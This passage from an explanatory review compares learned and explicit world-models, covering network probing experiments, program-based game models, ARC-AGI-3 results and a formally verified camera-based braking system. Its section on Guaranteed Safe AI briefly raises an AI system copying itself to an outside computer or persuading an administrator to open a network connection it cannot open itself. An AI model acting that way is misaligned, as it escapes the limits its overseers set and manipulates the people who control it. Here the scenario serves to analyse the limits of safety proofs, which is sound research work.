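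The results also don't show how the network applies the rules, because an illegal move could leave a trace in the activations whether the network uses one general rule or many local ones. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to later work, such as pushing the activations in the direction of a particular violation to see whether the network then makes that kind of illegal move.

### A joint experiment

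Behavioural and internal tests agree most clearly on the network trained on random Othello games. They part company on the taxi networks:

| Network | Internal evidence | Behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Probes read over 99% of squares, and edits change the moves | Passes compression, distinction and detours |
| Taxi routes, random walks | Probe finds 99% of locations | Passes distinction and copes with detours, but scores 50% on compression |
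| Taxi routes, shortest paths | Probe finds 91% of locations | Fails compression, distinction and detours |

The internal evidence in the last two rows is weaker than in the first. Vafa and colleagues compared their taxi probe with one that scored 10% on an untrained network, but they didn't edit the trained network's representation of the taxi's location to see whether the route changed. The shortest-path network may record the location without using it, or it may use the location but often compute it wrongly after a detour.

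To separate these explanations, researchers could train networks on different mixtures of shortest paths and random walks, and find the activations that encode location in each. They would then pick two histories that lead to the same corner and have the same destination, but after which the network allows different continuations. If the network relies on a single representation of location, copying the location activations from one history into the other should make the continuations agree. If they still disagree, something else about the history is affecting the route. The researchers would also need to check the test on two networks for which the answer is known, one trained by interchange interventions to use a single location variable and one built from separate rules for each route.

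Researchers could use the same networks to test the elicitation argument. They would teach each network a new task that depends on location, such as giving the distance to the nearest park, and teach the same task to a copy with its location activations removed. If the original learned from far fewer examples, its representation of location would be helping it to generalise. If the two learned equally slowly, the probe would have found a representation of location that the network couldn't apply to a new task, at least with that training method.

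## Whether explicit models can be accurate and large enough

A designer who doesn't trust a trained network's local rules can write an explicit model instead, but nobody has written one that covers as much of the world as large networks do. How much this matters depends on what the explicit model is for.

### The strength dilemma

In online debates about Guaranteed Safe AI, the proposal to prove that a system's actions are safe in a written model, critics have argued that the model would have to predict the world about as well as the system whose plans it checks. They say nobody knows how to build a readable model that could do this for a much stronger system than GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A perfectly readable model that only matched GPT-3 would be too weak to check such a system's plans, and it would predict nothing new, because developers can already train GPT-3.

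The critics accept that people can check some outputs without such a model, for example by proving that a piece of code doesn't leak information. They doubt that a new written model could handle any important cases that existing tools can't.

Proponents reply that a model needs to cover only the variables that affect one safety property. To prove that an AI system never copies itself to an outside computer, engineers might have to describe its machines, connections and permissions, but not medicine or history. Such a proof requires deep knowledge of a narrow subject, unlike the broad, shallow knowledge GPT-3 has. More ambitiously, a detailed model of the human body could support proofs about whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Those proofs would be useful even if an AI system that designs drugs knew a great deal that the model left out.

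This reply works if the designer can show that the omitted variables don't affect the property. To prove that a household robot stays away from the stairs, engineers need a model of its floors, wheels and motors. If the robot can also talk, it might ask someone to carry it upstairs, so the model must also include people. Similarly, an AI system that can't open a network connection might persuade an administrator to open one. The drug example has a different weakness, which is that a body model good enough for such proofs would be an enormous scientific achievement. The reply is therefore much stronger for systems that can act in only a few well-understood ways than for a general assistant.

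### Proofs about physical systems

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification is unlikely to give strong guarantees about AI threats in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, so someone has to establish that the symbols describe the physical system. This is easier for software, which runs on processors designed to follow formal rules, than for a human body or a city. Even an accurate model of a body or a city would need measurements of its current state, which may be impossible to collect in enough detail.

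Defenders can answer that a safety proof needs bounds, not exact predictions. An engineer can show that a lift cable will hold by assuming the weakest steel that the supplier's tests allow, without modelling every crystal in the metal. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they use sets of models. Inspections and monitoring can test the assumptions afterwards. But a bound has to allow for the worst case. The worst case for steel is usually only a little worse than the average, but for a new virus or a crowd of people it may be so bad that no useful action could be proved safe.

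### Learning a game as hundreds of programs

Games offer a way to measure how much an explicit model can cover. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used a language model to write small Python programs from short stretches of play in two Atari games. One program might express the rule that the player dies on touching a skull. Each program gives a probability distribution over the next value of some attribute, such as an object's speed, and the system multiplies these distributions together:

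P(next value) ∝ P₁(next value)^θ₁ × P₂(next value)^θ₂ × …

The weights θ come from fitting the model to recorded play, and the system drops programs with low weights. Suppose the player presses "left" beside a wall. A program about the controls gives moving a probability of 0.8 and staying still 0.2, while a program about walls gives moving 0.1 and staying still 0.9. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the probability of staying still is 69%. Raising the wall program's weight to 2 increases that probability to 95%.

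The system started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and then played for at most 3,000 steps, using its model to plan. The researchers compared it with WorldCoder, which writes one program for the whole game, and with PPO, a standard method that trains a network to choose actions without learning a world-model. They also tested altered versions of both games. Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. A positive score in Montezuma's Revenge means the player collected a key.

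| Agent | Pong | Pong, three balls and opponents | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World did best when data was scarce, and it alone reached the key. It still lost badly at Pong, where PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. The written model can also help train a network. Pretraining PPO in PoE-World's model of the game let it beat random play after 200,000 steps in the real game instead of a million, but didn't raise its final score.

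The programs worked from a list of objects with positions and speeds, supplied by a separate detector. The researchers had to patch this detector by hand for each game, which they say made it infeasible to test all the Atari games.

Searching for a single large program failed. WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000 and captured how platforms and ladders restrict movement. But PoE-World still predicted the whole next observation correctly in only 31% of random frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. Prediction accuracy was also a poor guide to planning. Removing the rules that exclude physically impossible scenes hardly changed accuracy but reduced the number of successful plans from five out of nine to two.

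### Learning from one life

Crafter is a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, some of which move at random. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes OneLife, a system that learned the game's rules from a single episode without rewards. A language model explored the game with only general hints about the genre, then wrote laws to explain each change it had seen. Each law has a precondition, an effect and a weight that the system fits to what happened in the episode. Only laws whose preconditions hold contribute to a prediction, so an event changes only the weights of the laws that made predictions about it.

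To test the learned model, the researchers mixed the true next state with states that broke the rules, for 7 to 11 candidates in all, and checked whether the model ranked the true state as most likely. OneLife did so 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% when they fitted the same laws with PoE-World's method and 0% for WorldCoder. Choosing at random would be right 9% to 14% of the time, so OneLife did better than chance but was still usually wrong.

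The model did better at comparing plans. In each of three scenarios, it gave the better of two plans the higher score, though guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In one scenario, the player could make a sword before fighting zombies or fight them at once. The true scores were 2.0 for making the sword first and 1.0 for fighting at once. The model estimated 2.03 and 1.67, so its score for the worse plan was much too high.

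OneLife started with even more help than PoE-World, because it rebuilt Crafter to provide the complete state as structured text. Neither experiment included a neural world-model trained on the same object lists and the same small amount of data. The results therefore show that many small programs can work better than one large one, but not that programs predict better than networks under equal conditions.

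### Finding the objects as well as the rules

In the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that plays these games without being given a list of objects. The system uses Claude Opus 4.8 to interpret the screen and write a program that predicts the next state and reward. If a prediction fails, the language model revises the program and tests it again on the recorded moves. The system also keeps written hypotheses, including ones still too vague to turn into code.

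A count of each action's effects guides exploration. Suppose pressing "right" moved the player six times and did nothing four times. The system assumes that the games are deterministic, so mixed results suggest that the model has left something out. The system adds one to each count and calculates the entropy, which is 1 for an even split between two outcomes and approaches 0 as one outcome comes to dominate:

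entropy of (7/12, 5/12) = 0.98

If the system then records whether there was a wall to the player's right, the results split into six cases without a wall, where the player moved, and four with a wall, where the player didn't. The average entropy falls to 0.59, and more results that fit this pattern would lower it towards zero.

On the 25 public games, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on a measure that compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5%. OPINE-World completed 20 games, but without the counts it completed 12 and scored 58.2%. The best other system in the main comparison scored 63.7%. The other systems were also all built on language models, and the researchers left out systems with much stronger base models, including one that had reported 85.1%.

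Most of the gain from the counts came from discovering mechanisms the reduced system missed, such as a button or a projectile. The programs predicted unseen moves worst when the researchers required the code to have a separate set of rules for each type of object, because many effects depend on several objects at once.

It isn't clear how much of the success comes from executable code. In another comparison on the same public games, agents based on GPT-5.5 did better with text notes than with programs whose form they could choose. The agents that did best had to simplify their programs and check them against every recorded observation, but they used far more resources. An agent based on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, completed every level with text notes alone.

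Trained networks can also write explicit models without a system like OPINE-World around them. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, describes how earlier models often noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that Astra, by contrast, recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand of its own. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its visible notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's tools for managing context, which also preserve reasoning that outsiders can't see. These scores come from a different set of games than OPINE-World's, so the results aren't directly comparable. Investigators can read the notes as an explicit model, but the gap between Astra's two scores suggests that the notes leave out information it can use.

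### A proof that includes a camera

None of these systems proves that its model is accurate or that an action is safe. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does prove a safety result, for a simulated car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a small camera image, and another uses that estimate and the car's speed to decide how hard to brake.

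No simple formula describes every image a camera could produce, so the researchers replaced the camera with a small network, g, that draws an image:

image = g(s, z)

Here s is the car's distance and speed, and z is a short list of physical conditions, such as lighting. Each condition has a fixed range, so people can see which conditions a proof is meant to cover. They can't read g's calculations in the same way, because its weights come from training on simulated images.

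The verifier divides the starting states, from 0 to 60 metres and 0 to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, it proceeds as follows:

1. It simulates many starting states and conditions and looks for a collision.
2. If it finds none, it calculates bounds on every image that g could draw, every braking command those images could cause, and every state the car could reach next.
3. It repeats this calculation over 11.9 seconds of driving.
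4. If the bounds are too loose to rule out a collision, it splits the problem into smaller parts or works backwards from the collision.

| Image generator | Method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older greyscale network | Earlier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older greyscale network | New | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour network | New | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

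The verifier hadn't yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells in the last row. An unsafe cell also doesn't necessarily mean the controller made a mistake, because in about 32% of the starting states the car is already too close for any controller to stop it in time. At full braking, the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second.

The proof covers the system with g in place of the camera. On simulated images it hadn't seen in training, g scored 0.823 for structural similarity (1 would be identical), compared with 0.489 for an earlier colour generator. No theorem connects this score to safety. If a real image made the car overestimate the distance more than any image from g does, the car could crash from a starting state in the "proved safe" column. The designers could add a margin for such errors, but they would have to estimate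 it from real images, and a larger margin would leave more cells unproved.

The networks are tiny. The colour version of g has 29,000 parameters, and the distance network has 98,000. The benchmark's original distance network has 1.73 million parameters and is more than twice as accurate, but the verifier proved only 10 cells safe for it in about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 120 cells for the smaller one. Adding a pedestrian's position and speed at the same resolution would increase the number of grid cells from 10,000 to 100 million. At the completed greyscale proof's average GPU time per cell, verifying them would take about ten million GPU-hours, though a less uniform grid might need far fewer.

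This is a small counterexample to the claim that weak models add little. The image generator represents almost nothing about the world, yet it made possible a proof that earlier tools hadn't produced. The proof was easier because the system's only action was braking and the obstacle never moved.

### Whether people could read a very large model

Wentworth, who proved the theorem about natural latents with Lorell, has argued that logical and probabilistic models are no more interpretable than deep learning. To see why someone might think so, consider this line from a robot's program:

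if floor_wet then slip_probability = 0.4

An explicit model is readable largely because its variables have meaningful names. If a learning process had instead produced "if v812 then v77 = 0.4", a reader would have to find out what v812 stands for by studying when it changes, much as researchers do with a unit in a neural network.

Others reply that large symbolic models can be both useful and readable, much as Ruthenis argued with the example of Wikipedia. They point to the game engine Unity, Pixar's image renderer RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz, where a programmer can find and change the part that handles collisions or infections.

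However, people designed these programs and named the parts as they wrote them. A learned model of the whole world would have to include everything from the usual colour of tyres to a mathematician's sense of which inequality to try next. Nobody knows whether it would keep a structure that people could follow, or how to label such intuitions automatically. Even if a learned program would be easier to read than a network, people might not be able to read either at the scale of a general AI system.

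Language models have made the problem of names easier, since they write code with names and comments. One of the laws that Khan and colleagues print lets the player make a stone pickaxe with one piece of wood and one of stone. The law doesn't check for a nearby table, which Crafter also requires. Anyone who knows the game can spot the omission and add the condition.

Names help less with understanding how rules combine. In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system, a person can read each program separately, but has to know the weights of all the relevant programs to predict what the model will do. Researchers could measure how much this matters by planting errors in learned programs of different sizes and timing how long programmers take to find them. Repeating the test with the names removed would show how much of the readability comes from the names.

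### Accuracy, cost and repair

The experiments don't compare the two approaches under equal conditions, but they do suggest where each has an advantage:

| | Design-first | Training-first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | PoE-World reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge but lost at Pong | PPO won at Pong after 20 million steps but never reached the key |
| Data from the game | Fewer than 1,000 frames of demonstration and 3,000 steps of play | More than a million steps to overtake PoE-World at Pong |
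| Main costs | Preparing the objects, having a language model write programs, and planning | Training, and then experiments to find out what the network represents |
| Readability | People can read individual rules, but may have to run the model to see how they combine | People can read any notes the network writes, but need probes and interventions for its activations |
| Repair | Edit a rule and test the model again | Retrain the network or edit its activations, then check for side effects |

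The data row leaves out the data used to pretrain the language models behind the design-first systems. PoE-World, OneLife and OPINE-World all rely on models already trained on vast amounts of text and code, so they don't show that explicit models can do without large trained networks. Once a program exists, though, people can inspect it without understanding the network that wrote it.

Explicit models should have their clearest advantage in repair, and Courtis and colleagues tested this by changing the rules of one game. When they changed how one existing object behaved, OPINE-World's usual program structure needed fewer edits and rounds of revision than either a single large function or a strict division by object type. The advantage shrank when a new level introduced new kinds of object and interaction, because the changes affected many parts of the program.

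Correcting a model can also require repeating a proof. Retraining the new image generator in the braking system would take less than a minute, but the completed greyscale proof took 1,043 GPU-hours.
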